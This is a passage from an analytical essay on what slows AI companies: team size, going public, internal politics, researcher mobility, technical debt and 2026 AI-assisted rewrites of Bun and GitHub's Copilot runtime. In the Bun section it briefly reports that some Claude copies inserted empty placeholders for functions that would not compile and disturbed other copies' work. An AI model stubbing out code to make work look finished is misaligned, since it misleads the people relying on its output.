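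Neither side measures bureaucracy, and three authors may work under more layers of management than twenty. The direction of the effect of team size is disputed even for papers, so a forecaster has no good reason to assume that an AI company's ideas become less novel just because more people work on each one.

### What changes when a company goes public

Studies of companies that list their shares on a stock exchange provide better evidence about cause. Listing changes procedure, but it also makes managers answerable to outside investors and lets employees sell their shares. Simply comparing companies before and after listing would mislead, because companies often list just after a breakthrough and would probably have slowed down anyway.

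*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011) studied innovative US companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, comparing 1,488 that went public with 323 that withdrew. Because companies that withdraw may have worse prospects, Bernstein also used changes in the Nasdaq stock index in the two months after each filing. A fall makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research.

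To see roughly how his method works, suppose a third of companies would list whatever the market did, a third would withdraw whatever it did, and a third would list only if it rose. Suppose listing lowers a company's innovation score by 30 points. Companies that file before a rise will then score 10 points lower on average than those that file before a fall, because the market changes the decision of only a third of them. Dividing 10 by one third gives the 30-point effect of listing. This estimate applies only to companies whose decision depended on the market.

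Bernstein measured a patent's quality by how often other patents cited it, relative to patents of the same year and technology. In the working paper, quality fell by about 50 per cent after companies listed. Andrews (2013), in a Stanford summary of a later version, gives about 40 per cent over five years. The number of patents did not change, which suggests that companies moved to safer projects rather than doing less research. Inventors were about 18 per cent more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 per cent. The drop in quality was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and could more easily resist investors. Listed companies made up some of the loss by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. Within five years, patents from the acquired firms made up more than a fifth of the listed companies' portfolios.

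Listing also adds bureaucracy. *Going Public and the Internal Organization of the Firm* (Bias, Lochner and colleagues, 2022) used social security records to compare 325 newly listed German companies with similar private ones. From two years before listing to two years after, companies not already at the maximum number of layers in the data added one on average. The share of middle managers doubled. Growth in staff, sites, industries and regions explained only about half of the extra layers. Bias and colleagues suggest that hierarchy may help to explain Bernstein's result, but they did not measure innovation. Firms may also choose to list when they are ready to become more orderly.

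This friction is changing as AI companies move to go public. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

A forecaster should not simply take 40 per cent off these companies' progress. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This gives public shareholders almost no control, so Anthropic's managers resemble the protected executives in Bernstein's sample. Employees' incentives may still weaken, because they could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, according to *An important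 barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026). The 2026 version of the German study (Bias, Lochner and colleagues) also finds that most of the reorganisation happens in preparation for listing. If Anthropic followed that pattern, its recent record already includes part of the effect.

### Who decides what goes into a model

Unlike these studies, Lambert describes how AI companies work internally, drawing on the Tülu work and on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier companies. Lambert thinks a company can easily put more people on acquiring data, writing evaluations and integrating the pieces. Separate teams can also make the many product decisions that don't depend on how the company trains the model. But Lambert writes that spreading the final decisions about a model's architecture and data over more people "seems impossible".

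Proposed changes to a model have to share a few large pretraining runs a year, where they compete for room and can interfere with one another. Ten proposed changes can be combined in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, far more than any company can test at full scale, so somebody who understands the whole model has to choose which ones to include. If ten committees each made a sensible decision about one change, the result could still be a bad model. This is less of a problem in post-training, where teams can add improvements almost continuously.

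Internal politics does most damage when a lab is deciding what goes into a model. Lambert warns of senior directors who block a release until it includes their own departments' results, teams that force their way into an important project, and managers who put somebody's work into the model so that the person has a contribution to show. Suppose eight teams each offer a data set, and tests show that two of the sets make the model worse. A leader who follows the tests will leave those two out, but if each team's director can block the release, the easiest way to ship is to use all eight.

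Leaders can also order a team to adopt a technique that the team's own experiments do not support. Such orders sometimes succeed, because many techniques work, but Lambert considers them a bad precedent. The people who train the model are the first to learn what it can do. If leaders do not get that information, they may unknowingly move people and chips to a failing project.

Lambert recommends keeping the core modelling team small as the company grows, sharing information widely, and separating teams only where they do not need to design things together. For example, one group can work on post-training algorithms while another shapes the model's character. Someone would still need the authority to refuse the two bad data sets.

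Outsiders cannot check most of this account. Lambert names no company in his examples of failure, and he infers that several companies have a healthy culture from the pace of their releases, so he cannot show that the culture caused the success. He thinks Google took the longest to develop such a culture, after several reorganisations, and that Meta still seemed to be trying. One reader of the essay suggests that the problem may be temporary, because less will depend on a handful of people if companies learn to assemble models from separately trained parts. Asked what limits training projects most, Lambert names compute, followed by people willing to keep grinding through data experiments.

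### Blocking work that everyone says they want

Employees can delay a project even if they have no formal power to forbid it. Sarah Constantin (2024) describes this in *The Great Data Integration Schlep*, drawing partly on her job in 2016–17 at Palantir, a software company that gathered customers' scattered records for them to analyse. She writes that it was often easier to sell a large company a multi-million-dollar contract than to get the data needed to fulfil it.

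Some obstacles were security rules. One company required possible suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it agreed to buy anything, and departments within a company sometimes had conflicting policies. Employees also feared that the new tool would replace them or make their work look bad, departments did not want to help their rivals, and many people were busy. The company would gain from the project, but a manager who opened a database took on extra work and risk for little of the reward. An executive could therefore want the project while every department delayed it. Palantir assigned at least a third of its staff to work at customers' sites, where persuading people to share data was a crucial part of the job.

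One customer had about ten data scientists whose job was to produce a single risk score for another department. The head of that department did not trust statistics and discarded the score. A study of the data scientists' output would have found nothing wrong, since they delivered what the company had asked for.

Constantin wrote mainly about how slowly established companies adopt AI. But AI developers also want private business data for training and have to negotiate for it. The same incentives may operate inside an AI company, where a team with good training data might keep it for its own project. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

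Several readers objected to the essay. One, who works in the software industry, expected large companies to set up standard ways of sharing their data within a few years. Another argued that a capable AI could learn from public data and its own experiments without going through existing companies. A third said a company could give an AI the same access as an employee, but someone replied that banks grant access project by project and want a person to be accountable for it. Constantin found the chatbots of 2024 disappointing at cleaning up data. Models have become far better at this since then, but that alone doesn't give managers a reason to share their data.

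### The case for procedure

Whether a review justifies its delay depends on what it protects. A week spent checking the design of a three-month pretraining run saves about 13 weeks if it finds a flaw that would have ruined the run, so the check saves time on average if the chance of this is more than about 1 in 13. A two-day approval for a one-day experiment cannot save time, because the researcher could repeat the experiment in less time than the approval takes. This fits the finding that requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no clear link with performance. A company can also have reasons for review other than speed, as with OpenAI's pauses and safety reviews.

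Some rules exist so that no one person controls a process from end to end. Regulators often require someone other than the author to approve a change. DORA recommends that colleagues give this approval while the work is in progress, with automated tests to catch errors. It suggests reserving change boards for telling teams about one another's plans and for decisions that trade speed against business risk.

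Layers of management also have a use. In the economic theory that Bias and colleagues draw on, everyone in a flat organisation has to learn to solve every kind of problem. In a hierarchy, employees pass the hardest problems up to the people best able to solve them, so everyone else needs less training and is easier to replace. The drawbacks are more communication and less flexibility.

Large organisations also bring money. *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision* (Almazan, Swem and colleagues, 2025) found that US companies invest more after going public and borrow from more lenders on better terms. Money matters a great deal to AI developers because it buys chips, and Lambert calls compute the largest determinant of success. A researcher who waits two days for permission to use a large cluster may still learn more in a month than one who can use a small cluster immediately.

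Good management can also raise output directly. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) interviewed managers at 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each company on 18 practices, such as tracking performance, setting targets and rewarding good work. Companies with higher scores were more productive and more profitable, though success may also pay for better management. To test causation, Bloom and other colleagues later gave randomly chosen textile plants in India months of free management consulting, and productivity in those plants rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. However, textile plants repeat the same operations every day, so standard procedures probably help them more than they help researchers, who seldom need to repeat an experiment.

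## Competition for researchers

Even a well-managed company loses output when rivals hire away its researchers, and the company that hires them gains some. Each move transfers a researcher's labour, but it also affects the whole field by spreading knowledge and breaking up teams. The old colleagues keep much of what they learned from the researcher while the new ones start to learn it, but the experience of working with particular people mostly disappears. Frequent job changes could therefore speed up a field or slow it down, depending on whether the knowledge that spreads is worth more than the teamwork that is lost.

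### The market in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, disputed this, telling employees that only a few candidates for senior roles had received offers of that size. Ordinary pay is far lower but still high. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was offering base salaries above $400,000 in August 2026 and was worried about what would happen if its staff became extremely rich. In China, packages for the most sought-after specialists have reached 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

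Shares may explain more of the moves than salaries do. Google pays its researchers largely in shares, which have limited room to rise because the company is already worth more than $4 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares that might multiply in value once they went public. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, suggests that this is the simplest explanation for why several senior researchers left Google for the two companies in June 2026. Anthropic lost part of this advantage when it listed in November.

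Departure rates are less extreme than pay. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, on people whom the main companies hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, 80 per cent were still at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. That is equivalent to annual losses of about 11 per cent at Anthropic, 12 per cent at Google DeepMind, 18 per cent at OpenAI and 20 per cent at Meta. For comparison, data in Akcigit and Goldschlag's *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (2023) imply that about 16 per cent of American inventors left their jobs each year between 2000 and 2016.

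SignalFire's figures cover all employees, not just researchers, and mostly predate Meta's 2025 offers. The firm also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. The second imbalance arises partly because Google DeepMind had many more people who could leave.

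Some researchers leave to start rivals. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and two more of OpenAI's leaders, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, later founded Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, respectively. Investors now back such founders quickly. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026 and started a company two months later. According to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026), investors valued the company at $2 billion before it had a product, revenue or a public name.

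Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that keeping his team stable is the one interest he cannot compromise on, and that losing that stability is his biggest risk. 万 reports that DeepSeek's paper on its V4 model marked ten of its nearly 300 authors, all core researchers, as having left. That share, about 3 per cent, may understate the loss, because people who had left since mid-2025 included leading contributors to DeepSeek's base models and its reasoning model.

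### What the company left behind loses

The effect of a resignation is hard to measure because people don't resign at random. If a researcher quits a struggling project and the project then fails, it might have failed anyway. Economists therefore study deaths, which remove people from their teams for reasons usually unrelated to how the work is going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, and who had an average of 47 co-authors each. It matched the surviving co-authors with similar scientists who had worked with living stars, and compared changes in the two groups' output. After a star died, co-authors published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for quality, and did not recover.

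Output fell more for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's own. It fell no more for those whose star had good connections to funders, so losing the star's influence with funders does not seem to explain the decline. Recent and close collaborators were not affected significantly more than others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. If so, losing a leading researcher may reduce output at an AI company even among people who never worked with that person day to day.

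Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied inventors more generally, using US tax and patent records. They identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They followed about 14,000 co-inventors of the dead and 13,000 co-inventors of the living. Eight years after the death, the bereaved co-inventors earned 4 per cent less and had 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have.

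The losses in this study were greatest for people who had worked extensively with the dead inventor, and they came mostly from inventions the two could no longer make together. Colleagues at the same company who had never shared a patent with the inventor lost nothing, and their patenting rose slightly, perhaps because they inherited resources or promotions. People who had earned more than the inventor did not have significant losses either.

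The two studies probably disagree about closeness because they cover different kinds of work. Medical professors mostly run separate laboratories and exchange ideas, whereas inventors often build one thing together, as the staff of an AI company do when they train a model. The inventor study is therefore the better guide to AI companies, and it suggests that a researcher's departure mostly harms their own team.

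A resignation may harm a team less than a death does, because a former colleague can still answer simple questions within the limits of a confidentiality agreement. But it may also do more harm, since someone who resigns can help a competitor or persuade teammates to follow.

### A departure halfway through a training run

Suppose six people look after a 12-week pretraining run, and one of them leaves for a rival after six weeks. The chips keep running, and the company keeps her code, settings and logs, but it loses whatever she knew and had not written down. In the third week, for example, the model's error jumped. She traced the jump to a damaged batch of data, skipped the batch and restarted from a saved copy, but mentioned this to colleagues only in passing.

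In the eighth week the error jumps again. She would have recognised the cause in half a day, but her colleagues take four days, and they have to discard everything the chips compute in the meantime. The run ends three and a half days later than it would have if she had stayed, a delay of about 4 per cent. If the error had not jumped again, her departure would not have delayed the run.

Replacing her takes more working time. Say the company needs eight weeks to hire someone, who then works at half speed on average for 12 weeks while a colleague spends a quarter of that time teaching them. The team loses 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 person-weeks, about 5 per cent of what six people work in a year. When it develops the next model, the team may also lose time retesting a few design changes that she knew had failed in small experiments.

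A researcher's knowledge of a particular training run will be out of date within a generation or two of models, but the habits of a good working partnership take longer to replace. Jaravel and colleagues found that inventors' losses after a co-inventor's death kept growing for years, and that partnerships became more valuable with each project the partners shared. But the losses appeared sooner in technologies where inventions take less time, so AI researchers would presumably notice them sooner than most inventors.

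Good records would have prevented much of the delay. Suppose each of the six had spent two hours a week logging problems and their causes, and that this had cut the delay from four days to one. Over the whole run, the log would take 18 working days, or about $31,000 at a salary of $400,000. If the run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, the three days saved are worth $7.2 million. The log therefore pays for itself if the chance that such a departure leads to such a delay is more than about 1 in 230, and it is useful even if nobody leaves.

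With access to a team's messages, code changes and logs, an AI assistant can recover some of what people forget to log. It could find the passing remark from the third week within minutes and answer many of a new hire's questions without taking up a colleague's time, but it cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded. More of the reasoning survives if an AI ran the experiments, because it leaves a record and rivals cannot hire it away. However, much of the loss in the inventor study came from inventions that two people would have made together in the future, which a record of past work cannot replace.

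### What the hiring company gains

A researcher who changes employers is not allowed to take documents or code, but if she knows that a certain design fails at large scale, she can save her new colleagues weeks of computing. She also arrives without her old team. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who had depended on their teams later produced fewer and less influential patents, but inventors who moved to a new company together became more productive.

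Companies have a reason to hire groups of researchers who have already worked together. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its foundation models, in about a year, and ChinaTechNews reports that roughly 30 of them joined Tencent. If those 30 had worked together before, their move helped Tencent and hurt ByteDance more than it would have if they had been strangers to one another.

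A researcher can also become less productive after joining a large company. Akcigit and Goldschlag linked patents to the job histories of about 760,000 American inventors. They compared inventors hired by large incumbents (companies more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees) with those hired by companies no more than five years old, matching the inventors on age, industry, date of hiring and output over the previous four years. Afterwards, the incumbents' recruits earned 12.6 per cent more, but they applied for 6 per cent fewer patents and received about 12 per cent fewer citations.

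The economists suggest that incumbents sometimes hire inventors to keep their ideas off the market. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its product, and an inventor has an improvement that would cost 30 to develop and raise these earnings to 120. A start-up would develop it, because it would take over the market and earn 120 − 30 = 90. The incumbent would gain only 20 by spending 30, so it would not develop the improvement itself. But it would lose its 100 if the start-up succeeded, so it can outbid the start-up by paying the inventor, say, 95, and then shelve the idea. The inventor earns more and produces less, as in the data.

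The data do not prove that this happens, and Akcigit and Goldschlag do not present their estimates as causal. Slow approvals at large companies would also reduce an inventor's output. The shelving explanation also fits frontier AI poorly, because it assumes that each incumbent is threatened by a single start-up. Google gains little by shelving an idea if OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers may soon find it too. The measured fall in output is more relevant. Google and Meta meet the definition of an incumbent, so a forecaster should not assume that they gain as much from a recruit as a younger company would, however much they pay.

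### What happens to the field

A field can do well after losing a leading researcher, even if that researcher's collaborators do badly. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while active. Former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the scientist's speciality, while people who had never worked with the scientist published almost 9 per cent more. Within five years, these outsiders' extra papers fully offset the collaborators' decline. The extra papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

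Most of these newcomers came from other specialities and had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. This suggests that a prominent researcher can hold back alternatives to their own approach, so AI companies may also try more varied ideas after such a person leaves. But a biologist can enter a new speciality with an ordinary laboratory, whereas a newcomer to frontier AI needs many chips. The researchers warn against applying their results to fields that depend on very large projects. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI also remains in the field, so the departure gives others less opportunity to pursue alternatives.

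Studies of non-compete agreements measure the effect of job changes more directly. These contracts stop employees from joining or founding a competitor for some time after they leave. Supporters argue that companies will invest less in research and training if staff can take the results elsewhere. Critics reply that new ideas often depend on knowledge people carry between employers.

In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) tested both arguments using every change in US state law on non-competes from 1991 to 2014. Courts made most of these changes by setting precedents, so states' economic plans are unlikely to explain them. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce by a typical amount, its citation-weighted patents fell by 16 to 18 per cent compared with other states, and the effect lasted at least ten years.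 Companies invested more in research and other intangible assets, as supporters of non-competes predict, but still produced fewer patents.

Johnson and colleagues give several reasons to think that the spread of knowledge explains much of the fall. Inventors changed jobs less often, and patenting fell most in the technologies where job changes fell most. Patents that cited another American company's work fell twice as much as patents that did not. Companies' reported use of trade secrets didn't change, which suggests that they weren't keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. The research didn't simply move to other states either. The economists estimate that the same change in every state at once would reduce patenting by 23 per cent.

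Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, found a similar fall of 13 per cent for an average-sized change in the law. The fall in their data came mainly from established companies, whereas Johnson and colleagues found an especially large effect on start-ups.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, does not enforce non-competes. Some scholars credit this policy with helping Silicon Valley overtake Boston's technology cluster. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2005), in *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to the Valley's, which suggests that state law plays a part. But workers in California's other industries changed employers no more often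 than their counterparts elsewhere, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. Fallick and colleagues argue that frequent moves help innovation only under certain conditions, which the computer industry probably meets and most industries do not.

### Whether high mobility slows AI down

The non-compete studies suggest that AI would progress more slowly if California began to enforce these agreements, but they don't show that every additional job move helps. American AI companies already operate where staff are free to leave, and offers of $100 million could push mobility past the point where it speeds up progress.

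Competition for researchers could slow AI development in several ways. Researchers who leave to found companies have to rebuild the data pipelines, training code and tests they had at their old company, and they divide the available chips among more projects. A company that fears departures may let fewer employees see its results, making it more likely that two of its teams will run the same experiment. Moves can also take people out of frontier research altogether. ChinaTechNews describes senior staff leaving China's large companies for start-ups that apply AI to one industry, or for traditional businesses that want to adopt it.

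Researchers' moves between companies can also benefit the field. AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, and hiring a rival's employee is one of the few ways to learn them. This makes each move more valuable to the field than it would be if companies published everything. Researchers also tend to leave projects they expect to fail. A Chinese recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says that only about a dozen companies in the country can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. If a company outside that group gives up and its engineers join one of the dozen, the field loses a weak project but keeps most of their skills.

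On balance, the evidence suggests that movement of researchers between organisations helps the field as a whole, even though it harms individual teams. The evidence is strongest for ordinary job changes and weakest for cases where a whole model depends on the person leaving.

As with other frictions, a forecast needs correcting only if the rate or pattern of departures changes. Anthropic's listing could change both, because employees who can sell their shares can afford to retire or start companies. Suppose its departures rose from 11 to 20 per cent of staff a year, and each lost the company 17 person-weeks of work, about a third of a year. The share of output lost to departures would rise from 3.6 to 6.5 per cent, a one-time drop in output of about 3 per cent. If the company's output was growing by 58 per cent a year, the low end of the earlier estimate for a company that doubles its staff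 annually, this would set it back by about three and a half weeks. This calculation treats all employees alike, but Jaravel and colleagues found that co-inventors lost more when the person who died was more senior. The departure of a few senior people could therefore delay a company for much longer.

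## Technical debt

When an engineer leaves, the company keeps their code, including shortcuts that perhaps only they understood. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), Ward Cunningham compared shipping such code to going into debt. He argued that a little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, but that every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. Enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

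In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham recalls that he used the comparison to debt to explain to his boss why the team kept rewriting code that already worked. The programmers understood finance better as they went along, and the program slowed them down wherever it still reflected their earlier ideas. He didn't mean careless work, though the term now also covers careless shortcuts.

### When repair pays

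The principal of a technical debt is the work needed to repair a shortcut, and the interest is the extra time the shortcut adds to each later change. If the repair takes P days and the shortcut adds i days to every change, repairing it saves time if the team has more than P/i changes still to make.

Suppose an engineer is hurrying to start a training run and writes a data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips, that accepts only one file format. The team must then convert every new data source by hand, which takes an extra day each time. A general loader would take ten days to write, so the team would recover that time after ten new sources, or five months if it adds two a month. If the team plans to replace the whole pipeline in three months, it should keep converting by hand, because that would take six days rather than ten.

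The shortcut may still have been the right choice. If writing the general loader first would have left 50,000 rented chips idle for four days at $2 an hour each, the delay would have cost $9.6 million. But once the run has started, the repair can get harder the longer the team postpones it. If each source converted by hand adds half a day to the repair, after ten sources the team has lost ten days and needs 15 more to fix the loader.

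Deciding how carefully to engineer research code is harder because nobody knows how many times it will be changed. Researchers abandon many experiments, and careful engineering on those would be wasted. Successful experiments go into the next model, often with their shortcuts intact.

### Debt in machine-learning systems

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) argued that machine learning systems accumulate all the usual technical debt of software, plus some that engineers cannot find by reading the code. The paper drew on experience at Google, years before today's language models, and did not measure how much time engineers lost to this debt. Its main categories still apply to a modern training pipeline.

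One source of technical debt in machine learning is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues summarise as "changing anything changes everything". A model learns from all its data together, so engineers cannot improve one input in isolation. For example, a team might build a better filter for removing duplicate web pages. If the filter also deletes many near-identical programming tutorials, the next model could be worse at coding, even though nobody meant to change the coding data.

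Unstable data dependencies arise when a team relies on data from a system that other people keep changing. Suppose one team scores web pages for quality and another trains on every page that scores above 0.7. When the first team corrects an error that inflated the scores, the second team loses a fifth of its data. The second team could keep a frozen copy of the old scoring system, but someone would have to maintain the copy, and it would gradually go out of date.

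In a hidden feedback loop, a system influences its own future training data through the outside world. For example, people publish text that a language model wrote, the model's developer collects it to train the next model, and a quality filter trained partly on such text may favour the same style. Two separate systems can also affect each other. Sculley and colleagues give the example of one system choosing the products shown on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them.

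Glue code carries data into and out of general-purpose software packages. A paper by Sculley and colleagues suggested that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent glue. The glue comes to depend on a package's peculiarities, which makes it hard to switch to a better package. Old experiments also leave unused branches in the code. The paper cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code started running again.

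An ordinary bug often crashes the program or makes a test fail, but these debts may only make a model slightly worse, and the team may take weeks to notice. Checking a repair also takes chips, so in machine learning the principal includes compute as well as labour. An engineer might fix the duplicate filter in three days and then need 1,000 chips for a week to compare models trained with and without the fix. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $336,000, about ten months of a $400,000 salary.

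### How much developer time debt takes

The best-known estimates come from Terese Besker, Antonio Martini and Jan Bosch. In a survey for *The Pricey Bill of Technical Debt* (2017), software professionals estimated that debt wasted 36 per cent of all development time. For *Technical Debt Cripples Software Developer Productivity* (2018), the same researchers asked 43 developers to report their lost time twice a week for seven weeks, and the developers reported losing an average of 23 per cent. In about a quarter of the cases where these developers ran into old debt, they had to add more.

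The lower figure is probably more accurate, because people remember the past few days better than a whole year. But even in frequent reports, developers have to guess how long the same task would have taken in clean code. They may blame debt for difficulty that comes from the task itself, or overlook workarounds they have grown used to. They also misjudge their own speed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a controlled study in which AI tools did not make experienced open-source developers faster, and over-optimism about the tools was one likely reason.

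If technical debt does take 23 per cent of developers' time, removing all of it at no cost would raise output by 30 per cent. A company whose output grows by 58 per cent a year makes that gain in about seven months anyway. The trend already includes a steady loss of 23 per cent, but if the share rose to 36 per cent within a year, output would be 17 per cent below the forecast.

### Code written with AI

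AI tools could raise or lower this share. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how they affect maintenance in an experiment with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. The median completion time was 31 per cent shorter for those who used AI. The researchers then randomly assigned these versions to new participants, who had to extend them without AI. The new participants took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the version they received had been written with AI.

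The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. It followed each piece of code through a single further change, so debt that builds up over months would not have appeared. To look for slower effects, He and colleagues studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared how these projects changed with how 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor changed over the same period.

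In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared. But warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and stayed higher, and the code became 42 per cent more complex. Most of the added complexity came from the code getting longer. With size held constant, complexity rose by about 9 per cent.

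He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affects later work. Their model's coefficients imply that when code becomes 42 per cent more complex without getting longer, developers add about 22 per cent fewer lines the following month. A 9 per cent rise in complexity reduces the lines added by about 6 per cent. (Their text gives a larger loss of 64.5 per cent for each doubling of complexity. At that rate one doubling would cancel the gain from Cursor, but they calculate elsewhere that this would take roughly a threefold increase.) Debt therefore explains only part of why the early gain disappeared. He and colleagues think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool, since output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

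*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studies agents that write and submit whole changes on their own. It reports that the agents raised code complexity by about 39 per cent and warnings by about 18 per cent. Only projects that had not used an AI code editor before sped up much, and most of that gain came early.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same projects, comparing those that kept written instructions for AI tools alongside their code, such as coding rules or design descriptions, with those that did not. Agents increased the number of commits by 28 to 38 per cent whether or not a project had such files. Among projects new to AI tools, complexity rose by 53 per cent in those without instructions and by 27 per cent in those with them. Teams that write instructions may be more disciplined, so the files themselves may not account for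 the difference. In a separate set of company projects, teams never revised 74 per cent of these files after adding them.

The damage may not extend to a program's overall structure. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted AI agents with 77 that did not, counting structural flaws such as groups of components that depend on one another in a circle. Over the six months after adoption, the adopting projects had on average 12.8 per cent more code than they otherwise would have had, while the number of flaws barely changed. Flaws per thousand lines were 6.7 per cent lower on average, and 9.5 per cent lower by the sixth month, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn that this is not an improvement, because the same flaws were spread over more code.

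These studies suggest that AI tools add debt mainly by adding code. Their measures cannot separate code that provides features the team wanted from duplication or padding that the team has to maintain for no benefit. Most of the projects were also small, with three contributors or fewer in half of those that adopted Cursor, and the tools have improved a great deal since 2025.

Poor code slows down AI agents as well as people. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 465 sets of changes written by agents, which other agents then reviewed and corrected. The reviewing agents used more tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) when the code scored badly on a measure designed for human readers. They took more steps and read more material but didn't make more comments. So technical debt still burdens a company that hands maintenance to agents, partly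 by raising its computing costs.

Review can also get worse as the volume of code grows. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of practitioners, 47 per cent of the 137 respondents reported poorer code review and 50 per cent reported temporary workarounds. One described submitting AI-written code without review because of a deadline. These are impressions rather than measurements, and they have the same weaknesses as developers' estimates of lost time.

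### The rewrites of 2026

Engineers long regarded rewriting a large program as a mistake. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months typically takes 18 or more. The team keeps adding features to the old version and then has to rebuild them in the new one.

Two rewrites in 2026 escaped this problem. One was the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and their mistakes caused a steady stream of leaks and crashes. The new version is in Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers would have needed about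 a year to convert the program by hand, with no time for other improvements, and the team would never have done that.

Sumner instead used Anthropic's Claude to port 535,496 lines in 11 days. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

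At first, some copies ran commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work. Some also put empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile. Each time, Sumner corrected the instructions rather than the code. He merged the new version once it passed all the existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

The work used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Three engineers paid $400,000 each would have cost about seven times as much. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and the new version fixed 128 old ones. In one test, memory use after 2,000 builds fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. But the 11 days do not include a good deal of later work. Eight weeks after the merge, the team had completed 11 rounds of security review but had released the new version only as a preview.

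GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports his estimate that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The rewrite used about $120,000 worth of tokens and three weeks of Toub's own time. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so users did not have to wait for new features.

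GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates reviewed the changes and built the parts that connect the software to other programming languages, though nobody read all 800,000 lines.

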